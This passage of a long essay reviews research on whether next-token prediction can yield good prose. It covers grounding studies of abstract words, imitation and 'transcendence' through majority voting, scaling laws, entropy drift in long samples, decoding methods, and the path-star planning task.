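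Read offers a different explanation for the same habit. Giving an abstraction a taste or a colour is, in Kriss's words, a "cheap literary effect", and it impresses people who are reading quickly. Companies fine-tune their chatbots to please such readers, so the habit could come from post-training rather than a lack of senses. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* describes a similar diagnosis by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who calls a flashy move that wows the reader an "eyeball kick". Some of the examples there come from an experimental model that OpenAI trained specifically to write fiction. One of them, about emotions "dyed and draped over sentences", is from the grief story that Kriss also quotes. That story is Kriss's main example, but it is poor evidence about what prediction alone produces, because the model that wrote it had special further training.

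Comparing base models with their post-trained versions is a better way to separate the two explanations. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) did this in *The Grounding Gap*, a larger study of abstract words. Repeating an earlier experiment with people, they gave 21 post-trained models 293 abstract nouns, such as "stability", and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. A language model then sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and association with other words. For each category, the researchers checked whether the nouns that drew many such answers from people also drew many from the model being tested. They averaged the four correlations into a score, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

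Two groups of people would match each other at about 0.97. The best model reached 0.38, GPT-5.4 reached 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. Larger models did not reliably do better than small ones. People named emotions or inner states 32.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 13.5 per cent for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Word association accounted for 45 to 48 per cent of these two models' answers and 26 per cent of people's. The people in this experiment answered in German, which might explain some of the difference, but a second experiment with 235 abstract words and different categories gave much the same result, with 0.37 for the best model and 0.92 for people.

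The models did much better at rating words directly. When asked how strongly a noun relates to colour, touch, emotion and eleven other dimensions, the best model gave ratings that correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.87. On this task, larger models did better. So the models have much of the relevant knowledge but use it differently from people when they answer freely. Asking them to recall personal experiences of the thing in question lowered the match with people for all three of the leading models tested.

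Chlapanis and colleagues were able to compare base and post-trained versions of only two small models:

| | Match with people | Emotions and inner states | Word association |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.41 | 23.9% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, post-trained | 0.37 | 17.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 0.45 | 22.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained | 0.36 | 17.6% | 44.0% |

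The post-trained versions mention feelings less often and match people less well than the base versions, as Read would expect. But the base versions are still far from people and rely on word association at least as heavily, which fits Kriss's picture of a system that learns about the world through words.

The comparison is rough, though. Base models needed three worked examples to answer in the right format, and examples that favoured one category shifted their answers towards it by 6 to 8 percentage points, about as large as the difference in the share of feelings.

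The versions of Qwen3 that also process images matched people slightly less well than the text-only versions of the same size. This is only weak evidence against the idea that giving models senses would fix the mismatch, because the two sets of versions may differ in other ways and processing images is not much like bodily experiences such as hunger.

The study also measures how typical a model's associations are, and typical associations don't make good prose. Comparing the sea to a plate, for example, relies on an association most people don't make. A model could match people perfectly on this test and still write only clichés.

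### The imitation ceiling

Another objection is that a model trained to imitate people will write like the average person, or at best like the most skilled of them. The first claim is mistaken because the model learns the distribution of people's writing rather than its average. An average of Hemingway and Henry James would write medium-length sentences. A model that has learned the distribution of their work writes short sentences on some runs and long ones on others, and rarely anything in between, because the log loss penalises it for putting probability on text that neither would write.

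A model can imitate the better writers in its training data if the text so far resembles their work. Suppose that 1 per cent of stories online come from excellent writers, and that a certain kind of opening sentence is 20 times as common in their stories as in others. After one such sentence, the chance that the author is excellent is about 17 per cent. After a second, if it counts as independent evidence, the chance is about 80 per cent, and a model with accurate probabilities will usually continue the story as an excellent writer would. But if the model then writes a flat sentence, that sentence is evidence of an ordinary author, and the rest of the story is likely to be flatter.

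Andreas reports a test of this kind of steering in which Lin and colleagues wrote questions whose most common answer online is wrong. With a neutral prompt, about 38 per cent of the answers were truthful, and larger models did worse than smaller ones, as one might expect if they are better imitators. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered the share of truthful answers to below 20 per cent. A prompt that presented the answers as the work of a careful "Professor Smith", with examples from unrelated questions, raised it to 58 per cent, so the model could answer more of the questions truthfully than it did when imitating people in general.

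Good prose is harder to ask for in this way than truthful answers are. Truthful answers share a property that a model can check against other things it has learned, but the words "by a great novelist" appear above blurbs, parodies and school exercises as well as great novels. A page of excellent prose is a clearer signal than those words, but someone has to write the page first.

None of this takes the model beyond the best writer in its training data. In the 2023 podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel raised this version of the objection, and Sutskever disputed it. Sutskever said that if the network is smart enough, you can ask it what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. This may work, but training doesn't directly reward it, because there are no texts by the imaginary person for the model to predict. Only experiments can show whether a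 model can extrapolate from good writers to better ones.

A stronger argument is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives an example, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of doctors writing up cases of a new disease they don't understand. They simply record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A model that has to predict the fever from the cough can't examine the patient, so to predict well it needs something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors didn't have. The prime factors in the last section are another example, because they are easier to choose than to recover.

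So training can push a model's understanding past that of the people who wrote the text, but the same doesn't directly follow for the quality of its prose. To predict a bad novelist well, a model has to predict the bad sentences. It may also learn to recognise what is wrong with them, since many stories online are followed by readers' complaints, and predicting the complaints requires noticing the faults. But when the model continues a story, its objective is to predict what the author would write next, so what it learned from the complaints affects the continuation only if the author would have known it too. The AGI Friday piece, which says there is no clear limit on how smart these models could become, praises Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for software, mathematics and finding sources, then adds "still not writing". Fable 5 has had extensive post-training, so that remark doesn't settle what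 next-token prediction alone can do.

### How a model can beat everyone it imitates

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, identified a way for a pure imitator to outperform all of its sources. It works like a majority vote. For example, three judges of whether sentences are grammatical might each be right on 70 per cent of sentences, always give the same verdict on the same sentence, and make errors independently of one another. All three would be right on 34.3 per cent of sentences (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two would be right on 44.1 per cent (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). The majority would therefore be right on 78.4 per cent, more than any single judge.

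A model trained on the three judges' verdicts learns their average. If two judges accept a sentence and one rejects it, the model gives "accept" a probability of two thirds. Sampling at temperature 1 then reproduces the dissenting verdict a third of the time, and the model is right 70 per cent of the time overall. Near temperature zero, the model always gives the more probable verdict, which is the majority's, so it is right 78 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it is right about 73 per cent of the time.

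Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting plain sampling can never beat the best expert, because its expected score is the average of the experts' scores. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to have produced any given answer. They suggest that without this assumption a model might do better by giving some experts more weight than others. A model can weight experts this way if it can tell from the text who is writing.

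Low temperature can also combine what different experts know. Suppose one expert knows all of history and guesses at chemistry, another knows all of chemistry and guesses at history, and each question has ten possible answers. On a test that is half history and half chemistry, each expert scores 55 per cent. A model trained on both experts' answers gives the right answer to every question a probability of 55 per cent and each wrong answer 5 per cent, so at a low temperature it scores 100 per cent.

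To test the theory, the researchers trained small transformers on the moves of human chess games from an online database of about a billion games, without giving them the rules, the board or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers measured each model's strength in 300 games against a chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models both played at a rating of around 1500, well above the players in their training games. The third did not exceed 1500.

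Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity. Weak players blunder in different ways, so their blunders cancel out, but players rated up to 1500 made measurably more similar choices. Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, presumably those where a weak player would have blundered.

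A majority vote removes only the errors that people don't share. If three independent judges are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority verdict is right only 35 per cent of the time. Sampling at a low temperature will likewise increase the frequency of clichés and of factual myths that most writers repeat.

In prose, a vote also removes distinctive choices along with errors, because both are rare and differ from one writer to the next. Suppose ten novelists are each finishing the sentence "The sea was …". Each writes "calm" a quarter of the time and otherwise uses an image that none of the others would. A model that averages the ten gives "calm" a probability of 25 per cent and each novelist's private images a combined 7.5 per cent. Sampling near temperature zero, which made the chess model stronger than its teachers, makes this model duller than all ten novelists, because it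 writes "calm" every time and each of them chooses something else three times out of four.

Chess positions usually have a few good moves and many bad ones. Spelling, arithmetic and consistency of plot are similar, but the choice of an image is not. A writer would want the vote to apply only to the first kind of decision, but a single temperature setting applies it to both. Nucleus sampling comes closer to this because it keeps more options where writers differ, but it would probably still exclude "plateful".

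## How writing changes as models grow

If next-token training leads towards good writing, larger models should write better, because their loss is lower. Short samples from base models did become much harder to distinguish from human text as the models grew. In longer samples of prose, though, large models drift away from human text almost as fast as small ones.

### Human and machine prediction

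In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon measured how predictable English is by having a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. After each guess, Shannon revealed the correct letter. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the person guessed 89 correctly, or 69 per cent. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

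In a second version, the person kept guessing until they found the right letter, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. These numbers contain all the information in the passage, because someone who guessed in exactly the same way could use them to reconstruct it. Shannon used how often each number came up to calculate limits on the entropy of English. When the person knew the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, and he calculated an entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. A bit is the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely every time, the entropy would be 4.76 bits.

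People do much worse when they have to guess whole tokens. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, built a website that showed players a random piece of web text, asked for the most likely next token, and then revealed the true one. Sixty players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, was right 56 per cent of the time on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a small model with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), scored higher than every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

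Some of the gap comes from the format, because players were not used to thinking in tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. It may also have shrunk because this filter removes many rare names, which models know better than people do.

Models are trained to give good probabilities rather than single guesses, so the researchers ran a second game to compare people's probabilities with a model's. Because nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, 54 participants read passages and saw two candidates for the next token, the true one and one generated by GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. They said how likely a given candidate was to be the true one, choosing from 11 values between 1 and 99 per cent. Each answer gives a ratio between two probabilities, and the researchers combined 1,640 answers to estimate people's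 loss on web text, which was higher than GPT-2 small's. They warn that the estimate is rough, because people are bad at stating probabilities and some players found the scoring hard to understand.

GPT-2 could predict web text better than people while writing much less coherently than they do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to weigh every plausible continuation, but a writer only has to find one good one. Broad knowledge also helps with prediction, such as knowing which surname is likely to follow a politician's first name. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model may predict better than people because it knows more, and could still be poor at planning. Models first beat people at next-token prediction years ago, at a size that now seems tiny, and this did not mean they could write as well as people.

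### Scaling laws

In the early 2020s, researchers found that a model's loss falls in a regular way as developers make it larger and give it more text. Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 published the best-known versions of these scaling laws. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

L is the loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers find the other values by training many models and fitting a curve to their losses. If α is 0.3, for example, making the model ten times as large halves the second term. Each further halving needs another tenfold increase in size but lowers the loss by a smaller amount.

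E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and text. It is an estimate of the entropy of the training text. Researchers cannot observe E directly, so they estimate it by extending a fitted curve beyond any real model.

The models that Shlegeris and colleagues tested follow the general pattern that larger models have lower loss. On text from the Pile, a large public collection, a model with 125 million parameters had a loss of 3.1 nats per token, one with 1.3 billion had 2.6 and one with 6 billion had 2.3. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) If a token covers four or five characters, the largest model's loss is 0.65 to 0.8 bits per character, which is within Shannon's range for English. The comparison is loose because the texts are different.

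### Readers and GPT-3's news articles

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss, but not which tokens the model gets better at predicting or whether readers will notice. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, provides early evidence on what readers notice. GPT-3 was then a base model, so post-training could not have affected this evidence.

The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from a news site and had models of eight sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. They put three real news articles in the prompt first, because GPT-3 otherwise tended to treat an article's opening as a tweet and write replies to it. For each model, about 80 people in the United States read a mixture of its articles and the originals, and judged whether a human or a machine had written each one. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers also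 tested articles from a deliberately bad model. The accuracy figures exclude "I don't know" answers, and guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Model | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% |
| GPT-3 Small (125 million parameters) | 76% |
| GPT-3 Medium | 61% |
| GPT-3 Large | 68% |
| GPT-3 XL | 62% |
| GPT-3 2.7 billion | 62% |
| GPT-3 6.7 billion | 60% |
| GPT-3 13 billion | 55% |
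| GPT-3 175 billion | 52% |

Readers' accuracy fell clearly from the smallest model to the largest, although they did better against the Large model than against the Medium one. In a repeat of the test with the largest model and articles of about 500 words, readers were again right 52 per cent of the time.

So scale alone, with no post-training, took short machine-written news articles from fairly easy to almost impossible for ordinary readers to spot. But few of these readers, in 2020, had seen much machine-written text. The daily chatbot users in Russell and colleagues' study were almost never fooled, but they judged text from post-trained chatbots, so we can't be sure they would have caught GPT-3. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, also reports that people generally get better at spotting machine text as passages get longer.

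A short news article is also an easy assignment, because the headline supplied the subject and the article only had to sound like news. Readers correctly identified GPT-3's most convincing article, on a split in the United Methodist Church, as machine-written only 12 per cent of the time. In its least convincing one, a television presenter tells the actor Joaquin Phoenix three times in a row that he can change his mind, and the story keeps returning to whether he will wear a tuxedo. Readers still identified that article only 61 per cent of the time.

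### What a plot turn adds to the loss

Much of what readers care about, like the culprit's name in Sutskever's detective novel, hardly affects the average loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5 nats per token on a novel of 100,000 tokens, or 250,000 nats in total. In the novel, the narrator gets a letter from a sister everyone thought was dead. An attentive reader would have given this turn a 50 per cent probability, but the model gives it 1 per cent. The model's extra loss is ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9 nats, which is 0.0016 per cent of the total.

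The model could make up for this by learning that the author writes "grey" rather than "gray". Raising the probability of the right spelling from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the loss by 0.59 nats each time, so seven uses of the word reduce it by more than the plot turn added.

The mistake doesn't increase the model's loss later in the book either. With teacher forcing, the model predicts the remaining chapters from the book's actual text, including the letter that reveals the sister is alive. When the model writes the story itself, the same mistake matters much more, because the sister comes back in one version out of a hundred instead of one in two.

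Defenders of next-token training can reply that late reductions in loss must come from rare, hard tokens like these. Even small models learn spelling, grammar and stock phrases, and no model can reduce the part of the loss that comes from the text's inherent unpredictability. The skills needed to predict the hard tokens are also useful in more than one book. A model that learns to track what each character knows will lower its total loss by a few nats on almost every story.

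This must be true in the limit. If half of all novels that reach this point bring the sister back, the model's mistake adds 1.6 nats to its loss on average, because it predicts slightly better than the attentive reader on the other half. A model whose loss on such novels was within 0.000016 nats per token of the minimum could not make a mistake this large. But real improvements are much larger than that margin. Among the models on the Pile, going from 1.3 billion to 6 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.3 nats per token, nearly 20,000 times as much.

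Until a model gets close to the lowest possible loss, it can keep lowering its loss for a long time by memorising facts, because many of the rare, hard tokens it has yet to learn are things like surnames, dates and the names of chemicals. We therefore can't tell from the loss alone whether a model has learned to plot or just memorised more surnames. Studies of models' inner workings, however, suggest that latent planning also grows with size.

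### LeCun's argument about errors

The loss doesn't measure error accumulation either. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has argued that it dooms every model that writes one token at a time. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reproduces the calculation from LeCun's slides. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

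P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets 0.1 per cent of tokens wrong, its chance of writing 1,000 tokens without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. For a novel of 100,000 tokens, the chance is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. A better model only delays the problem. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1 per cent, and about every 700 at 0.1 per cent.

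The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, as noted on the slide. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. If errors cluster, the result can be very different. Suppose nine texts in ten contain no errors, and the tenth has an error rate of 1 per cent. The average error rate is still 0.1 per cent, but 90 per cent of 1,000-token texts are free of errors, instead of 37 per cent.

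LeCun's formula also treats a single error as fatal. Miranda suggests comparing it with a model in which text can get back on track. If, at each token, a text that is on track has a 0.1 per cent chance of going off and a text that is off track has a 2 per cent chance of recovering, the chance that the text is on track at any given point never falls below about 95 per cent, however long it gets. Miranda proposes testing which formula fits real systems that have an automatic checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but reports no results.

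A novel has no such checker, but it also has no fixed set of correct answers, so later text can repair a mistake. If a character's brown eyes turn blue in chapter 9, the writer can explain in chapter 10 that she wears contact lenses. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* similarly argues that text can differ from anything in the training data and still be coherent and true. But errors might also make further errors more likely. LeCun's formula covers only the chance of avoiding a first error, and what happens to the text after that is an empirical question.

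### Measuring the drift

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured this without deciding what counts as an error. It compared a model's log loss on human text with the model's entropy as it writes. If the model's probabilities were accurate, the two would be about equal, because the model would be as uncertain about its own text as about human text. A model is entropy calibrated when the two match. If the entropy rises above the loss, the model has reached a point in its own text where it no longer clearly predicts what should come next.

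Low loss guarantees very little about this. Braverman and colleagues prove that the gap between the loss and the average entropy per token is at most

√(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε) / T)

Here ε is the most by which the model's loss per token can exceed the minimum, T is the length of the text and M is the size of the vocabulary. (The model must first mix in a tiny share of random text, so that no probability is too close to zero.) For a text of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the gap can be as large as 1.5 nats per token even if ε is only 0.00001. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 48 nats, which guarantees nothing because the entropy can never exceed 10.8. The bound comes from Pinsker's inequality, so it describes the worst case, and a real model might do much better.

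The models of 2019 drifted. Braverman and colleagues measured this in perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long samples. The three other models they tested, which had different designs and training texts, drifted in the same direction.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) asked whether larger models have solved this. (Steven Cao of Stanford is not the Cao who proved the theorem with Vempala.) They tested base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story from a Reddit writing forum with its prompt, or a solution to a programming problem with the problem itself. The model then continued the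 text for up to 1,024 tokens by plain sampling. They used 5,000 examples of each kind of text.

The models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from the beginning of a passage to the end, while their entropy on their own text kept rising. This entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones for Wikipedia articles and stories, but more slowly in the larger models for code.

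To quantify this, Cao and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the calibration error, which is the gap between the average entropy and the average loss. An exponent of zero means model size makes no difference, and a negative exponent means larger models have smaller errors. The prediction in the first row comes from a simple theory about word frequencies.

| | Wikipedia | Stories | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
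| Theory | 0.09 | −0.10 | −0.33 |
| Pythia and Llama 2 | about 0 | about 0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

The exponent averages about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code across the four families. Making a model ten times as large therefore cuts the error by about 11 per cent for prose and by half for code.

The newer families do better than this average suggests. With an exponent of −0.13, the largest Qwen2.5 model, 144 times the size of the smallest, would have about half the smallest model's error on prose. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer models improved because their developers added a late stage of training on better and less varied text. The developers of three of the four families have not published their training details, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of size from that of data.

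### What rising entropy looks like

Cao and colleagues print samples from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Where entropy is very low, the model repeats itself or copies its training text, as in a long list of tropical storms. Where entropy is very high, the text becomes incoherent. One sample reads "Kiwi tossed with autoimmune syrups and served on the rocks", and another is a string of broken web code. Samples with entropy in between scored best on an automatic measure of similarity to human text.

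Text with moderate entropy can still be incoherent, however. In a sample the researchers class as high quality, a game show debuts on 13 August and has a special showcase "the following evening on August 19". The model was no more uncertain than usual when it wrote this. Entropy can show that a model's text has become completely incoherent, but it doesn't detect a contradiction that the model generates with low uncertainty. The drift that Cao and colleagues measured is therefore only part of what can go wrong in a long text, and their samples were under a thousand words long.

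### Why size helps so little with prose

Cao and colleagues attribute the difference between prose and code to how many rare words each contains. Shannon had already plotted word frequencies for English. The most common word, "the", made up 7.1 per cent of text, the second, "of", made up 3.4 per cent, and the nth had a frequency of roughly 0.1/n. Frequencies that fall this slowly have a heavy tail, meaning that rare words are individually unlikely but together make up a good part of the text.

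In their simplified theory, a model learns words by counting them in its training text, and then writes by drawing words at random in those proportions. If it happens to write a word that it saw only once in training, it doesn't know how to continue and produces high-entropy text from then on. The drift therefore depends on how much of the training text consists of words that appear only once. If the nth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/nᵅ, this share changes with the number of training words, m, in proportion to

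m^(1/α − 1)

For the programming solutions, α is 1.5, so the exponent is −0.33 and ten times as much training text cuts the share by about half. For the stories, α is 1.11, so the exponent is −0.10 and ten times as much text cuts the share by only a fifth. With a heavy tail, adding training text brings in many new words that appear only once. To reduce the share for the stories to a tenth of its current value, the developer would need about ten billion times as much text.

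Real language models don't draw single words at random, and modern ones break rare words into familiar tokens. But Cao and colleagues suggest that ideas and situations in text also have a heavy tail, so a larger model still encounters some things only once in training, learns to produce them, and then can't continue the text properly. That would be especially a problem for fiction, where an unusual situation is often the point of the story. The evidence for the theory is thin, though. It comes from three sets of text, two of which behave alike, and code differs from prose in many ways besides word frequencies. Cao and colleagues say the theory needs testing on more kinds of text.

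### The price of keeping text on track

Chatbots can write more than a thousand words without becoming incoherent. Cao and colleagues wanted to know how this fits with their results, so they compared plain sampling with sampling at lower temperatures and with post-trained versions of the same models.

Lowering the temperature to between 0.95 and 0.8 reduced the entropy, and at some setting the entropy matched the model's loss at the same temperature. This setting was similar for small and large models, so the large ones needed about as much correction. But the correction also raised the loss on human text, because a model at a lower temperature gives less probability to the unusual words that people use. Truncation can raise the loss even more, because the model gives zero probability to any human text containing a word that the truncation rule excludes.

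Instruction tuning, the kind of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, also lowered the entropy and raised the loss. In the largest models, the entropy often ended up too low. Llama 3 was an exception. Instruction tuning seemed to make its calibration worse, but the researchers suspect a technical fault in how their code handled its tokens. The other models became more stable by losing some of the range of human writing. A chatbot's steady prose over several pages therefore doesn't show that next-token training has overcome the drift.

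Braverman and colleagues had already shown that this trade-off is avoidable, at least in theory. Their method applies something like a temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens. It raises the probability of every possible text to the same power and rescales the results to add up to one. This makes the entropy match the loss and never makes the loss worse, but it requires a sum over every possible text, which is impractical to compute.

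Cao and colleagues prove that a more manageable method can do the same job. For each candidate token, it estimates the future entropy, which is how uncertain the model will be over the rest of the text if it chooses that token. The adjusted probability is then proportional to

p(token)^(1 + α) × e^(−α × future entropy)

where α is now a setting that the method chooses at each step to give the lowest loss. Suppose that two words each have a probability of 1 per cent. One is a fresh but sensible image, and the model expects 25 nats of entropy in the sentence that follows. The other is nonsense, and the model expects 45. A truncation rule that looks only at the current token treats the two words alike. With α at 0.1, the new method makes the image about seven times as likely as the nonsense word.

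The proof assumes developers can train a program to predict future entropy accurately, but nobody has yet shown this for long texts. The method would also need a separate predictor for every possible token at every position, or about 51 million predictors for 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical and present it as evidence that stable text doesn't have to be less varied.

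*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) has since introduced a working version that looks only four tokens ahead. To save time, it first identifies which candidates could still be chosen after accounting for their future entropy, and examines only those, usually a handful.

A GPT-5 version of ChatGPT judged stories written from prompts on the same Reddit forum. In each comparison, it chose between a story from one sampling method and a story from min-p, a standard truncation method. Stories from the new method won 58 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for keeping the 50 most likely tokens and 51 per cent for nucleus sampling. A four-point lead with an AI judge is weak evidence of better stories, and human readers might prefer different ones.

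The stories also overlapped less with one another than those from the truncation methods, and about as little as human stories do. The theory predicts this if a model can stay coherent without losing variety. But variety is only useful in text that makes sense. Sampling at a temperature of 1.5 produced the most varied stories, but nearly all of them were gibberish, and they won 0 per cent of their comparisons.

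## Experiments with artificial planning tasks

Cao and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement in newer base models came from size and how much from better training text. Some researchers avoid this problem by training networks on small artificial tasks, using a program to generate the examples and checking the answers automatically. If two networks differ only in their training objective, the objective must explain any consistent difference in their answers. The tasks don't resemble prose, but they require settling a later part of the text before writing an earlier part, as prose often does.

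### The path-star task

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan introduced the best-known of these tasks, called path-star, in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. The task uses a graph, which is a set of numbered points (nodes) with one-way links between them. Several arms of equal length lead outwards from a central node. The model gets a list of all the links in random order, followed by the start (the central node) and the goal (the last node of one arm). It has to write out the path from start to goal.

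Suppose there are two arms, the start is 12, the goal is 31, and the links are

7→31, 12→5, 88→63, 40→7, 12→40, 5→88

The answer is 12, 40, 7, 31. A person can find it easily by working backwards, because only 7 leads to 31, only 40 leads to 7, and only 12 leads to 40. Working forwards is difficult only at the first step, where both 5 and 40 are possible.

With teacher forcing, a model can predict most of the answer without using the goal. When it predicts the node after 40, its input already includes the 40, so it only has to find the link that begins with 40 and copy the other end. It can predict 31 after 7 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

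The trick doesn't work for the first step. To choose 40 over 5, the model has to trace the arm back from the goal. The later nodes could have helped it learn to do this, but once it predicts them perfectly using the trick, they provide no more training signal. The model can then learn only from whether its first step was right, and a partly correct way of tracing the arm gets that step right no more often than guessing. If the model had to combine four operations, with ten candidates for each, it would have to find one combination in 10,000 with no sign of getting closer. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under some assumptions, that this search takes exponentially longer as the number of operations grows.

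They trained three models on 200,000 graphs each. These are the results for stars with five arms, each with four nodes beyond the start:

| Model | Ordinary training | Path written backwards | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Mini, a small transformer trained from scratch | 19.1% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large, already trained on web text | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Mamba, a recurrent model trained from scratch | 20.2% | 99.1% | 0% |

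With ordinary training, all three models got about one path in five right, the rate they would get by guessing the first step. They got about half right on graphs with two arms and about a tenth right on graphs with ten. Yet they answered the training examples perfectly. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) explains that such a model memorises the first step for each training graph, which doesn't help with a new one.

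To confirm that the models relied on the trick, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen first step. On the five-arm stars, all three models followed the chosen arm to its end at least 99.5 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

When the models wrote the path backwards, starting from the goal, every step was a simple look-up and they learned the task easily. Teacherless training keeps the original order but replaces the revealed part of the answer with identical dummy tokens, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large learned to do this, learning the nodes nearest the goal first. But the objective is hard to learn. The two models trained from scratch failed on the five-arm stars, and GPT-2 Large failed when the star had 20 arms or the arms had 20 nodes.

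### Failures of training and failures of generation

In his argument about error accumulation, LeCun assumes that training has produced an accurate predictor, which then makes occasional mistakes as it writes. Software that checks the text and goes back after a mistake might fix that problem. In the path-star task, however, the model never becomes an accurate predictor. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first step, GPT-Mini completed nearly every path, even on arms of 40 nodes, so its mistakes did not come from accumulated errors. Checking software could still try each arm in turn, but it would then be choosing the path for the model to fill in.

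Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. In their example, Alex and Bob are fighting an evil king when Bob turns on Alex, fails to stop him, and is defeated. As he dies, Bob reveals that he was a double agent who had been ordered to attack and had failed on purpose. The author had to plan this explanation before writing the betrayal. A model in training can predict the explanation easily, because the preceding text already contains the betrayal and the confession. They conjecture that the model would therefore learn to treat betrayals as arbitrary events, and would write stories with random twists and contrived resolutions. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

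### Changing the examples

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a smaller transformer, which failed in all 11 attempts at each number of arms from two to five. Frydenlund then kept each arm's links together and in order, and put the start and goal before the graph instead of after it. With both changes, every attempt succeeded. But Frydenlund later pointed out that this layout allows another trick, because the correct first step is always the same distance before the goal in the list.

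Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found better repairs, which leave the links scrambled and keep next-token prediction with teacher forcing. One is to vary the goal, so that in the example above, some training questions would name 7 instead of 31. The model then has to trace only one link back to find the first step, and it can extend the same method to 31. Training on arms of different lengths also works, and so does randomly hiding or replacing some of the revealed answer. Models even learned to solve stars by training on more complicated, branching graphs.

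Some of these repairs leave the Clever Hans cheat available, so the cheat alone can't explain the original failure. Frydenlund argues that a model can learn a long search only if the training examples also teach it shorter parts of the same search. Frydenlund calls the conjecture about stories "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". However, the repairs became unreliable as the stars grew, even though no star had more than five arms or 15 nodes per arm.

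A model can also learn the original task if it trains on the whole text. Bachmann and Nagarajan had computed the loss only on the answer. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) computed it on the list of links as well, much as a base model trains on every token of a document. With enough examples, the paper's next-token models solved the task almost perfectly. It is not clear why predicting a list of random links helps, but the result makes the original failure look less relevant to base models.

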